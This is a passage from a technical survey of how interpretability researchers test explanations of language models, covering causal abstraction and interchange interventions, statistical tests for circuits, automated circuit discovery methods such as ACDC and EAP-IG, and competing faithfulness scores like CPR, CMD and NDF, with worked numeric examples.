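Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the model's answer unchanged if the hypothesis is right. Causal abstraction also makes replacements that should change the answer, and tests whether the model gives the new answer the hypothesis predicts. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces causal abstraction's development from a 2020 study that applied an early version to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) brings causal scrubbing, activation patching and circuit analysis under the same general theory and formalizes graded faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg had left to future work.

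The hypothesis is a high-level causal model, a short algorithm whose variables stand for concepts. The researcher aligns a variable with some features of the language model's internal signals, changes both in the same way, and compares the outputs of the algorithm and the language model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods that also scores circuits, gives an example from two-digit addition. The algorithm adds the ones digits, sets a variable called "carry" to 1 if the sum is 10 or more, and adds the carry to the tens digits.

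A test of the carry variable uses 17 + 25 as the base problem and 30 + 47 as the counterfactual. The algorithm carries a 1 in the first, because 7 + 5 = 12, and a 0 in the second, because 0 + 7 = 7. If the carry is set to 0 when the algorithm runs on 17 + 25, the tens digit is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the ones digit is still 2, so the answer is 32 instead of 42. The language model is then run on 17 + 25, but with the aligned features set to the values they had on 30 + 47. The alignment is supported if the model answers 32 and undermined if it answers 42. An answer of 77, which is correct for the counterfactual problem, also counts against the alignment because it means the swap transferred more than the carry.

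This operation is an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the algorithm and the language model give the same answer after the swap:

IIA = (1 / |D|) × Σ [H(b | do(X = X(c))) = N(b | do(Π = Π(c)))],

where H is the algorithm, N is the language model, b and c are the base and counterfactual inputs, X is the variable, Π is the set of aligned features, and D is the set of pairs. The square bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not.

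The choice of pairs also affects the score. Half of Mueller and colleagues' addition pairs are random, so the two problems often have the same carry, in which case the swap should not change the answer. In the other half, the tens digits match but the carry differs, as in 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, so the swap should always change the answer. Features with no effect on the answer would therefore score about 25%. They also exclude any pair that includes a problem the model gets wrong, so the results concern only how the model reaches right answers.

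They compared several ways of finding the features. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions in the model's internal signals by training directly on IIA. The other methods choose from ready-made features: individual neurons, the directions of greatest variation (principal components), or the output of a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to re-express each signal with a few active features). The simplest baseline swaps the whole signal. The table gives the average IIA across layers as a percentage, with the best layer in parentheses. For comparison, it includes a variable from a multiple-choice task, the position of the right answer in the list.

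| Features | Carry, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B | Answer position, Gemma-2 2B | Answer position, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) | 77 (93) | 77 (91) |
| Neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) | 63 (84) | 66 (73) |
| Principal components | 32 (44) | 37 (56) | 52 (81) | 53 (74) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 32 (44) | 38 (55) | 51 (65) | 58 (65) |
| Whole signal | 29 (35) | 35 (45) | 44 (77) | 46 (68) |

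Mueller and colleagues describe the carry results for Gemma-2 as no better than chance and those for Llama-3.1 as faint signs of success. They suggest the results differ because only Llama-3.1 treats a multi-digit number as a single token. Both models can often add two-digit numbers, Llama-3.1 with 96% accuracy, so they must have some way of getting the tens digit right, perhaps one that doesn't involve a separate carry.

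The multiple-choice results are much stronger. The hypothesis is that the model first computes the position of the right answer, then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the right answer is the fourth option, D, in the base question and the second option, labelled X, in the counterfactual. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should produce B, the second letter in the base question, whereas swapping in its letter should produce X. A high IIA for the position variable is therefore evidence that the model computes the position as an intermediate step, and comparing ordinary answers could not provide that evidence.

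Mueller and colleagues also applied the method to the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had found that these heads carry information about the identity and position of the repeated name. Mueller and colleagues separated the two signals, first by assigning them to different heads and then, more accurately, to features within the heads. This adds detail to the heads' role of "steering the name movers away from John", which the circuit's faithfulness score could not have provided.

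A low score is harder to interpret. Stanford AI Lab acknowledges that researchers have to work out which alignments to test, and may miss a causal structure if they test the wrong ones. Mueller and colleagues say that the carry variable may not exist in these models, or that the models may represent it in a non-linear form that none of the tested methods could capture.

### Can a flexible alignment fit any algorithm?

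Searching for non-linear features can make an alignment too easy to find. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, one can align any neural network with any algorithm if the alignment can be arbitrarily complex. They also aligned language models with random weights to an algorithm for IOI and reached an IIA of 100%, although these models could not do the task.

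For example, suppose that every addition problem produces a different internal signal in an untrained network. The signal then identifies the problem, even though the network has not calculated anything useful. A sufficiently flexible alignment can calculate the carry from the signal for 17 + 25 and select whichever replacement signal makes the network output 32. The IIA would be perfect even though the alignment, not the network, did the arithmetic.

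One reply is to restrict the alignment. DAS can only rotate the signal and select directions, so it can compute little itself. The carry results show that this restriction limits what DAS can fit, since it averaged only 31% in Gemma-2 even when trained directly on the score. But the restriction needs a justification. Sutter and colleagues argue that the definition of causal abstraction does not require linear alignments, and that without this limit there is no principled way to trade off an alignment's complexity against its accuracy. If a model represents the carry non-linearly, a linear method will miss it, and a method flexible enough to find it may also find a carry the model doesn't represent.

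Testing on new inputs gives some protection against alignments that merely memorize signals. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set with names and objects that do not appear in the public data, and such an alignment would fail on it. An alignment that has learned the task in a general way could still pass. A more direct check is to fit the same kind of alignment to an untrained copy of the model. If the IIA is just as high there, the trained model's IIA is no evidence about what that model learned. Researchers can make this comparison without first deciding whether models represent concepts linearly.

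### Null hypotheses for whole circuits

Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction both require an account of what a circuit's parts do, and many published circuits have only a partial one. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) instead tests whether a circuit meets three ideal criteria: it performs like the model, contains everything the model needs for the task, and has no unnecessary edges. The paper turns each criterion into a null hypothesis, a claim that a statistical test assumes to be true unless the data give strong evidence against it.

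The first test is for equivalence. If s is the score on a prompt and Δ = s(C) − s(M) is the circuit's score minus the model's, the null hypothesis is

|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| ≤ ε,

where Shi and colleagues set the tolerance ε to 0.1. The circuit should therefore beat the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The test ignores the size of the differences, so it can disagree sharply with a faithfulness score. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 too low on every prompt never beats the model, and it fails. One that is 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest passes.

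The second test, independence, checks whether the complement's score on a prompt is statistically independent of the full model's, as it should be if the circuit contains everything relevant to the task. This is stricter than requiring the complement to perform badly. A complement that always fails the task could still score slightly higher on prompts where the full model also scores higher, which would indicate that some relevant information remains outside the circuit.

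To test minimality, Shi and colleagues measure how much the score changes when they remove an edge from the circuit. For comparison, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one edge from that path and measure the change. They repeat this comparison step 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. The null hypothesis is that removing the real edge has a larger effect than removing a random one more than 90% of the time. If the test rejects this hypothesis for any edge, after a correction for the number of edges tested, the circuit is not minimal.

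Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two were synthetic, from transformers compiled from short programs so that the correct circuit was known. These two fitted the criteria well. The other four came from trained models.

| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Toy transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (predicting variable names in Python documentation) | Toy transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
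| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (comparing years) | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass in this table means only that the data did not reject the ideal. With too few prompts, a test might also fail to reject it for a poor circuit, and Shi and colleagues say they did not study how often this would happen in the equivalence and independence tests. A failure is firmer evidence, but a circuit that fails a test this strict may still account for much of the model's behavior on the task. For example, Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

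### Comparison with random circuits

A faithfulness gap of 0.46 is hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would score. Shi and colleagues therefore drew 100 random circuits for each comparison. They built each one by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit reached a chosen size. Their null hypothesis is that the candidate circuit is more faithful than a random circuit at most 90% of the time. To reject this at the 5% level, the candidate has to beat at least 96 of the 100 random circuits.

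All four circuits did well on this test. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. Evidently, not every large part of the model is highly faithful. But random circuits are a weak baseline, since they can easily omit an edge that the task depends on. Wang and colleagues' smaller naïve circuit was at least as faithful as their full one, so beating random circuits does not show that a circuit is better than other carefully chosen ones.

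Tests that removed the circuit gave less consistent results. Removing any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from its complement, but this did not always hold when the random circuits were drawn from the whole model. For IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit even did more damage than removing the entire model, but only when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, not with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

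### Weight-sparse transformers and the cost of strictness

OpenAI researchers tried to make strict tests easier to pass by changing the model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes small transformers for Python code in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero. Because each neuron has only a few connections, its function should be easier to trace. The researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks to a set standard. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

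One circuit determines whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node can be as small as one neuron. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for its type. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the output.

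Gao and colleagues validated their circuits by mean ablation, fixing every node outside the circuit at its average over the training data. The circuits still did their tasks, and ablating the circuits instead severely damaged the model's performance. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing requires values with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable, which held for some tasks but not consistently. It also requires any irrelevant node to be replaceable with any value it takes on the training data. In early experiments, this second condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

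For example, suppose a circuit gives the right answer a lead of 1.5, and the nodes outside it add anything from −2 to +2, with an average of 0. The lead is 1.5 on every prompt under mean ablation, but scrubbing's random values sometimes add −2 and reverse the answer. The intact model may avoid this because the outside nodes take suitable values on each prompt. If so, those nodes matter and the circuit is incomplete.

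Gao and colleagues argue that the loss of faithfulness from using mean ablation is "not so bad". They reason that an unnatural average value can affect the result only if the circuit depends on that node, and then it should usually do harm, so it is unlikely to make the circuit look better than it is. This is plausible for components whose exact value matters, but less convincing for noise, because in the example above the average helps the circuit by removing the variation. Gao and colleagues recognize this possibility and cite the damage from ablating the circuit as a partial safeguard, but they say that full confidence will ultimately require some form of causal scrubbing.

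They also found that a circuit can pass more easily when the test replaces signals with their values on a paired prompt than when it uses mean ablation. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the replacement signals still carry the right name, and a circuit can pass even if it omits the components that copy the name. Such circuits scored well but were "qualitatively unsatisfying".

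Gao and colleagues' best evidence for what the circuit's parts do came from a prediction about the unablated model. On a task that involves closing nested lists, they concluded that one head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and that a later head uses the average to determine how deeply the list is nested. If so, a longer list should dilute the signal, because two open brackets make up 20% of 10 tokens but only 5% of 40. As predicted, the model began to close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This supports the claim about averaging without any assumption about replacement values. However, sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took about a day of work.

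### What certified interventional fidelity certifies

Whatever the test, researchers run it on a limited number of prompts, and they often look at the results before deciding whether to continue. In July 2026, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposed a way to account for both. The researcher must first specify a score between 0 and 1, a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions. The method then certifies a statement about

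θ = E[Y(X, I)],

the average score Y over inputs X and interventions I from those distributions. The certificate is an interval that contains θ with a chosen probability, usually 95%. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, it remains valid if the researcher checks the results after every run and stops as soon as they look good enough. The researcher can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, provided that the calculation gives them correspondingly less weight.

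Asiaee applied this to IOI in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the clean logit difference that returned when the circuit's heads received their clean values during a run on the corrupted prompt, clipped to the range 0 to 1. A 13-head circuit averaged 0.972. Using a method whose intervals narrow when the scores vary little, Asiaee certified an average of at least 0.90 after 102 samples and at least 0.95 after 357. A simpler method needed 1,875 samples to certify 0.90 and had not certified 0.95 after 2,000.

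The certificate applies only to the interventions that the researcher specified. In another experiment, Asiaee compressed a network that recognizes handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then swapped some of their values with values from other images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best compressed version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time, and 64 samples were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. When the chance was 50%, the best agreement fell to 68.9%, below the 90% threshold.

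Asiaee says that the method does not show whether the score measures the right thing, or whether an explanation captures the causal structure of interest. In the IOI results, for example, a circuit of just three name movers had an average score of 0.964, and Asiaee certified after 110 samples that the average was at least 0.90. But this test restores the outputs the name movers had on the clean prompt, when they had already copied the right name. That can bring back the answer without any of the heads that worked out which name to copy.

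## Scoring formulas in automated circuit discovery

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand and calculated its faithfulness afterwards. Search algorithms now do much of this work, using a score at every step to decide which edges to keep. The researcher's choice of formula therefore affects both which circuit the search returns and how faithful that circuit appears.

### What ACDC minimizes

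ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the model's whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it ablates the incoming edges one at a time, using values from a corrupted prompt. It removes an edge from the circuit permanently if

KL(M ‖ C without the edge) − KL(M ‖ C) < τ,

where KL is the average divergence between the model's output M and the output of the current circuit C, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the current circuit has a KL divergence of 0.10. If ablating an edge raises this to 0.12, the increase is only 0.02 and ACDC removes the edge. If ablating the next edge raises it from 0.12 to 0.20, ACDC keeps that edge.

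The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. A hundred removals that each add 0.02 would raise the divergence by 2, so the researcher still has to score the finished circuit. The order of testing can also matter, as Conmy and colleagues found in one of their experiments. Like other noising searches, ACDC keeps only one of two redundant heads, and which one it keeps depends on the order in which they are tested.

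KL divergence suits a general-purpose algorithm because it doesn't require anyone to specify a right answer. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC with each task's own measure. On IOI, ACDC recovered the known circuit less well with the logit difference than with KL divergence, but on a task about Python documentation it did well with the task's own measure.

### What EAP and EAP-IG estimate

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed a much cheaper method, edge attribution patching (EAP). It estimates the effect of ablating each edge from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, a calculation that gives the slope of an output measure L with respect to every internal signal at once:

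score(e) = (e_corrupted − e_clean) × ∂L/∂e.

For example, if an edge carries the value 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the slope is −0.4, EAP predicts that ablating the edge will change L by (5 − 2) × (−0.4) = −1.2. The researcher ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k.

EAP cannot use KL divergence. It takes the slope of the metric on the clean prompt before ablating anything, where the model's divergence from itself is zero. Zero is the minimum, so the slope is zero for every edge. Syed and colleagues therefore used measures such as the logit difference, which gave the faster method a different objective as well.

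A straight-line estimate can fail in other cases too. If L is flat near the clean value of a signal but steep further away, EAP gives the edge a score near zero even though ablating it would matter. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, average the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), scores the edge from component u to component v as

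score(u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) × (1/n) × Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/n)(z − z′)) / ∂zᵥ, for k = 1 to n,

where z and z′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on them, and zᵥ is v's input. Five steps were enough in practice. Because the blended inputs give outputs that differ from the clean one, the slope of the KL divergence is no longer zero, and EAP-IG can use it.

Both methods estimate the effect of ablating each edge alone, then select the edges with the largest estimated effects. Neither tests a circuit during selection, so both rely on the assumption that these edges will work well together.

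### Overlap with a known circuit

Conmy et al. and Syed et al. judged their algorithms mainly by how well they recovered circuits that researchers had already found by hand. EAP did better than ACDC on two of three tasks, even though its estimates were inaccurate. On the Python task, its scores explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects of ablating the same edges. Syed et al. acknowledge that the circuits found by hand are imperfect and that the test can't be run on a task nobody has studied.

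Hanna and colleagues tested instead whether the circuits were faithful. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, they looked for circuits that had 1–2% of the edges and recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. EAP's circuits had high node overlap with reference circuits found by ablation, but were often unfaithful. On subject-verb agreement, they were completely unfaithful until they had about 1,000 edges. Unlike the other methods, EAP did not give a high score to the essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer.

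An overlap score counts every edge equally, so a candidate circuit can score high and still fail at the task. Suppose the reference circuit has 50 edges and a candidate has 49 of them and no others. The overlap is 98%, but if the missing edge is the only route from the prompt into the circuit, the candidate cannot do the task.

Hanna and colleagues then ran circuits for one task on another. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared nodes divided by the number of nodes in at least one of the two circuits. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap had a correlation of 0.86 with faithfulness. This correlation came largely from the extremes, since circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits succeed. Faithfulness was less predictable at intermediate levels of overlap.

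In one pair of tasks, the model names the country of a given capital in the first and the category of a given thing, such as "gems" for diamonds, in the second. The two circuits had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference, which probably arose partly because the category circuit was much larger. The circuits for two tasks about choosing a larger number had a similar overlap of 0.64, and each was highly faithful on the other's task.

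The results support testing faithfulness separately, as Hanna and colleagues recommend, but measuring overlap can still be useful. On the category task, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges. Circuits chosen by the measured effect of each edge did not do as well. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit might have done so well because it omitted heads that lower the model's performance. Comparing the circuit with a reliable reference circuit could reveal such an omission, but a faithfulness score could not.

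### One circuit, four formulas

Researchers who report "faithfulness" may be using any of several formulas. Let m be the logit difference, M the full model, C the circuit with its complement ablated, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. Wang and colleagues' score is the output gap, |m(M) − m(C)|. The share of the logit difference recovered is m(C) / m(M). *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses a third formula,

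(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

which sets the fully ablated model at 0 and the intact model at 1. Zhang and Nanda's score for restoring a single component has the same form.

The table shows scores for a circuit with m(C) = 3 in a model with m(M) = 4, at two values of m(∅). The KL divergence calculation assumes for simplicity that the two names are the only possible next tokens, so the model gives the right name a probability of 0.982 and the circuit gives it 0.953.

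| Score | Formula | Perfect score | If m(∅) = 1 | If m(∅) = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output gap | m(M) − m(C), ignoring the sign | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share recovered | m(C) / m(M) | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Normalized ratio | (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)) | 100% | 67% | 87.5% |
| KL divergence | Σ P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t)) | 0 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

The ratio changes even though the circuit and the model perform as before. With resample ablation, ablating every edge is the same as running the model on the corrupted prompt, so m(∅) depends on which prompt the researcher chose. For example, m(∅) could be 1 if the corrupted prompt still slightly favours "Mary", or −4 if it makes "John" the right answer.

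Subtracting the baseline keeps an empty circuit from getting credit. If m(∅) is 1, an empty circuit already recovers 25% of the logit difference, and the ratio correctly gives it 0. But a baseline of −4 inflates the ratio. A circuit that favors neither name has m(C) = 0 and scores (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 50%, so a score of 50% on such prompts doesn't mean that the circuit does half of the task.

The ratio also depends on which parts of the model researchers leave intact. Marks and colleagues built circuits from sparse autoencoder features and measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards. With this setup, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement.

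*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ratio to the circuit, which should score 1, and to its complement, which should score 0. It calls the second score completeness, as Yu and colleagues do for a similar test. On the same agreement tasks, a circuit of about 200 neurons inside the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B came close to both targets. Circuits built from the MLP layers' outputs had to be about 100 times larger. The size of a faithful circuit therefore depends partly on how the researcher divides the model into parts.

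### Scores above 1

The ratio has no upper limit. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) reported a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit of 65 features in Pythia-70m, a small open model. They studied sentences that readers tend to misread at first, such as "After the politician signed the bill". A comma next would make "the bill" the object of "signed", while "was" would make it the start of a new clause. They measured the difference between the logits of the two continuations.

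If the full model had a logit difference of 4 and a baseline of 0, a score of 3.48 would mean the circuit had a difference of almost 14. This can happen because some of the full model's features raise the logit difference and others lower it. Suppose the features that raise it contribute 10 and those that lower it contribute −6. The model's difference is then 4, but a circuit that contains only the first group has a difference of 10 and a score of 2.5.

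Hanna and Mueller think their circuit probably missed many features that push the other way. When they lowered the threshold for including a feature, the score moved towards 1, though not steadily. Getting close took many hundreds of features, more than they could annotate by hand. Their circuit for another type of sentence had 155 features and a score of only 0.20.

Hanna and Mueller could reverse the model's preference between the two continuations by setting the features they had interpreted to high or low values. Changing random features had no such effect, so these scores do not mean that the features they found were unimportant. The score of 3.48 is evidence that the circuit is not the whole mechanism. It also shows that a researcher who looks only for a high ratio could prefer a circuit because of what it leaves out.

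### CPR and CMD

Mueller and colleagues trace this problem to two different goals that researchers had both called faithfulness. One is to find the components that help the model perform a task. The other is to find every component with a substantial effect, including those that harm performance. Their benchmark, MIB, therefore has two scores for circuit-finding methods. Both use the normalized ratio, f, and both combine results from circuits of many sizes:

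CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, for k from 0 to 1

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1,

where C_k is the circuit that the method finds when it may keep a proportion k of the model's edges. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is better when it is higher. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is best at 0. Mueller and colleagues approximate the integrals from ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, joining the points with straight lines.

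If f never exceeds 1, CMD is simply 1 − CPR and the two scores rank methods identically. They can disagree only when some circuits outperform the model. Suppose that name movers contribute 6 to the logit difference and negative name movers contribute −2, so that the full model has a difference of 4, and that the baseline is 0. With half of the edges, method A finds a circuit with all the name movers and no negative ones, so f = 6 / 4 = 1.5. Method B includes the negative heads but misses a small part of the name movers' contribution, so its circuit has a difference of 3.6 and f = 0.9. If f is 0 with no edges and 1 with all of them, the three points give these results:

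| Method | f with half of the edges | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, without negative name movers | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B, with negative name movers | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Method A scores better on CPR, and method B scores better on CMD. A's CPR equals that of a method whose circuits all match the model, because A's excess at one circuit size offsets its shortfall at another. A's CMD of 0.5 shows that its circuits do not all match the model.

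Mueller and colleagues tested methods on four tasks and four models, though the slower methods could not run on all of them. They also used InterpBench, in which researchers train a model to implement a circuit they specified in advance, so they know which edges are correct. The InterpBench score is the probability that a method ranks a correct edge above an incorrect one, and guessing would score about 0.5. The table shows some of the results.

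| Method | InterpBench (higher is better) | CMD, IOI, GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CMD, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Ablating each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending internal signals | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
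| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Hanna and colleagues' version of EAP-IG, which blends inputs, had the best average results on both CPR and CMD. Uniform gradient sampling, which trains a mask over all edges to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible, came close to EAP-IG on CMD but did less well on CPR. Mueller and colleagues find this unsurprising because the method's training objective rewards closeness to the model rather than higher task performance.

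Ablating edges one at a time gives the exact effects that EAP and EAP-IG estimate, yet it performed best only on IOI in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they used fewer examples, as the method is slow, and because the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

The same method did worse than random scores on InterpBench. Information flow routes, which compares signals without intervening on them, matched the input version of EAP-IG on InterpBench but had a far worse CMD on IOI. This fits Hanna and colleagues' warning about overlap, though the comparison is indirect because the InterpBench results come from a different model.

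A good CMD is also weak evidence that a method's small circuits are faithful. The integral weights all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with up to 1% of the edges account for only 1% of its range. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% onwards, its CMD would be about 0.015. Yet Hanna and colleagues set out to find circuits with 1–2% of the edges, because people have some hope of interpreting circuits that small.

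This may help explain a conflicting result from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who compared EAP-IG with ACDC after matching the size of EAP-IG's circuits to ACDC's. In models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy and ACDC's recovered 79–99%. They point out that choosing the top k edges independently can produce disconnected edges that do not form a working circuit. They measured accuracy, whereas MIB uses the logit difference, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Still, a researcher who wants a small circuit should not choose a method by its CMD alone.

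### Right answers and the model's answers

Jacovi and Goldberg's guideline against human-provided gold labels also applies to circuits. A logit difference normally measures how much higher the correct answer's logit is than an incorrect answer's, so it depends on a judgement about what the model should say. This does no harm on prompts the model gets right, but on prompts it gets wrong, a circuit can score higher by giving a better answer than the model it is supposed to explain.

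Suppose the model wrongly prefers "John" by 1, so m(M) = −1, and suppose m(∅) = −2. A circuit that makes the same mistake by the same margin has f = (−1 + 2) / (−1 + 2) = 1. A circuit that correctly prefers "Mary" by 1 has f = (1 + 2) / (−1 + 2) = 3. CPR would score the second circuit three times as high, although it does not reproduce the model's decision. CMD would give the first circuit a distance of 0 and the second a distance of 2.

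CMD is therefore closer to faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. CPR is still useful for finding which components support an ability, but a high CPR should not count as evidence that a circuit explains the model's errors. CMD can also miss a mismatch between circuit and model if the researcher averages logit differences over many prompts before comparing them, since a circuit's better answers on some prompts can offset smaller leads on others. KL divergence does not use gold labels, and neither does a logit difference that measures the lead of the answer the full model chose.

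### Scores for single prompts

A circuit for IOI is meant to explain the model's behaviour on a whole class of prompts. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, instead look for the circuit behind a model's answer to one particular question. They found that the normalized ratio, which usually stays between 0 and 1 on IOI, becomes erratic on individual exam questions. They propose normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF):

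NDF = 1 − min(|m(M) − m(C)| / |m(M) − m(∅)|, 1).

This score is 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1), where |1 − f| is the distance inside the CMD integral. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is the worst possible score. Here m(∅) is the model's performance on a corrupted version of the question, in which "Which is the most possible answer?" replaces everything except the answer options.

The table gives three of Wu and Barez's examples from a set of marketing questions, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the model. The measure m is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. Their scores differ slightly from scores calculated with the rounded values.

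| Question | m(M) | m(∅) | m(C) | Ratio | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

Question 1 is a real case of a circuit that favours the right answer when the model does not. The ratio is 2.15, while NDF is 0 because the circuit deviates from the model by more than the corrupted question does. In question 2, the model did better without the question than with it, so the denominator is negative and the ratio is above 1 even though the circuit performs worse than the model. NDF gives more sensible scores in both cases, but it also has a small denominator, so the circuit for question 1, which is only 0.14 away from the model, gets the same score as the circuit for question 3, which is 1.09 away.

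Wu and Barez also use NDF to choose circuits. ACDC took about five hours to find a circuit for a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large, while EAP and EAP-IG took less than ten seconds, so they did not use ACDC. But EAP-IG alone needed about 200,000 of Llama's 386,713 edges to reach an average NDF of 0.6 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Wu and Barez therefore wrote nine paraphrases of each question with GPT-4o, ran EAP-IG on all ten versions, and kept the circuit with the highest NDF on the original question. This way, 5,000 edges were enough to reach 0.6.

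Part of any such gain comes from picking the best of ten scores, and the same question is used to select the circuit and to evaluate it. Wu and Barez checked this on astronomy questions by taking the best of ten random circuits. The best random circuit's NDF stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so selection alone does not explain the result.

Wu and Barez also tested whether a circuit's NDF predicts how useful the circuit is for reducing gender bias. For each of 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a strong bias, such as expecting "he" after "The doctor said that", they took the circuits with the highest and lowest NDF out of ten. They identified gender-related features in each circuit and set them to zero in the model. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the highest-NDF circuits and 0.23 for the lowest. The experiment covers one small model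 and one kind of bias, and it includes only prompts whose best circuit had an NDF above 0.8.

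## How ablation, averaging and prompts change the score

The same formula applied to the same circuit can give different scores, depending on how researchers ablate the complement, how they average over prompts and which prompts they use. Miller and colleagues varied these choices on three published circuits, including the one for IOI, and some scores changed enough to alter the verdict on the circuit.

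### Six choices in an ablation test

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test by six choices:

1. the granularity of the graph, whose nodes can be whole layers, heads, neurons or sparse autoencoder features
2. the type of component to ablate: nodes, edges, or complete paths from input to output
3. the replacement value: zeros, a mean, a value from another prompt, or a value that results from adding random noise to the token embeddings
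4. the token positions at which to ablate: all of them or only some
5. the direction, which is either to destroy the signal on a clean prompt or to restore it on a corrupted one
6. the set to intervene on: the circuit or its complement

Ablating complete paths is the most specific option, and causal scrubbing does this. The approach is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Even a model with a single component in each of 12 layers has 2¹² = 4,096 paths, since a path can pass through or skip each component. Miller and colleagues did not include this option in their experiments.

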